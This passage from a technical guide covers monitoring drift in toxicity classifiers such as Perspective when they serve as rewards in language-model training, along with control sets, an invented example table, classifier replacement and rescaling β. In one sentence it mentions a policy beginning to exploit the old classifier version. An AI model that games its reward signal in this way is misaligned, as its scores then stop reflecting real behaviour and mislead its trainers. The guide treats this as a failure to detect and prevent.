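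With a hosted service, the program should request a dated version if one exists. For each output, it should keep the same record as for the classifier's tests, along with the model name in the response. It should also note whether the score covers the whole text, because a difference in how the user's own code reads scores can look like drift. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM had read Perspective's score for the first passage the API singled out, while RealToxicityPrompts used the score for the whole text.

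The team also needs a fixed control set of texts to rescore on a schedule, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks that add models over time. For reward training, the set should contain the paired tests, harmful texts of several kinds and a sample of the policy's own outputs. Scoring a thousand texts would take under two minutes at Perspective's usual speed, so a program could rescore the set at every checkpoint. The program should score the set several times on the first day to measure how much the scores normally vary.

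The next table is an invented example with the same number of texts in each group.

| Control texts | Mean score, 3 March | Mean score, 10 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, mainstream English | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Harmless, AAE | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| Harmless, mentions gay people | 0.24 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Hateful, with slurs | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Hateful, without slurs | 0.31 | 0.50 | +0.19 |
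| **Average** | **0.34** | **0.34** | **0.00** |

The overall average is unchanged, but the classifier has become fairer to harmless texts and better at catching veiled hatred. The average of the five changes, ignoring their signs, is 0.084, which reveals the update. A program should therefore raise an alarm for changes within groups as well as for changes in the overall average.

The team should pause the run even though this update is an improvement. The earlier scores came from the old version, which the team can use again only if the provider still offers it. If the run is short, the simplest option is to restart from the reference model. For a long run, the team could discard the stored scores, continue from a checkpoint saved before the policy began to exploit the old version, and compare the result with a short run from the reference model.

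### Switching to another classifier

Before replacing a classifier, a team should run it alongside its replacement on the control set and a few thousand recent outputs. The two may agree much less than their names suggest. *Get more for less* (2024) scored 10,000 texts with both Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service and found a correlation of 0.60, which means one set of scores accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other. Part of the disagreement is legitimate, since the two services define harm differently.

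When the old and new classifiers disagree, only human readers, including speakers of the dialects concerned, can tell whether the new one has corrected an error or introduced a blind spot. The *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audit of possible successors to Perspective found that every model still agreed poorly with human judgments on reclaimed slurs, so a replacement may not solve an old problem.

The team must also choose β again, because the best policy depends on the reward divided by β. Suppose the old classifier's scores for the policy's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the new one's have 0.10. With the same β, the new reward will change the policy about half as strongly, measured in log-odds. Halving β restores the strength but also doubles the effect of any bias in the new scores, so the team should repeat the calculation for its paired texts before choosing β.

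The next step is a short training run from the reference model, with a second scorer and human readers checking the outputs. If that run goes well, the team can switch to the new classifier between training runs. The team can also average the old and new classifiers, but Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from averaging successive reward models over using the newest alone.

A team that compares a new policy with earlier ones needs fresh scores for both. Troshin and colleagues reran Perspective on three earlier methods in June and July 2024 and reported those dates with the results. They then repeated the evaluation with an open-weight classifier and found the same relative results. Anyone can still rerun that second evaluation after Perspective has closed. If a policy's outputs weren't saved, the team has to generate new outputs, which is possible only if it has kept the policy's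 weights.
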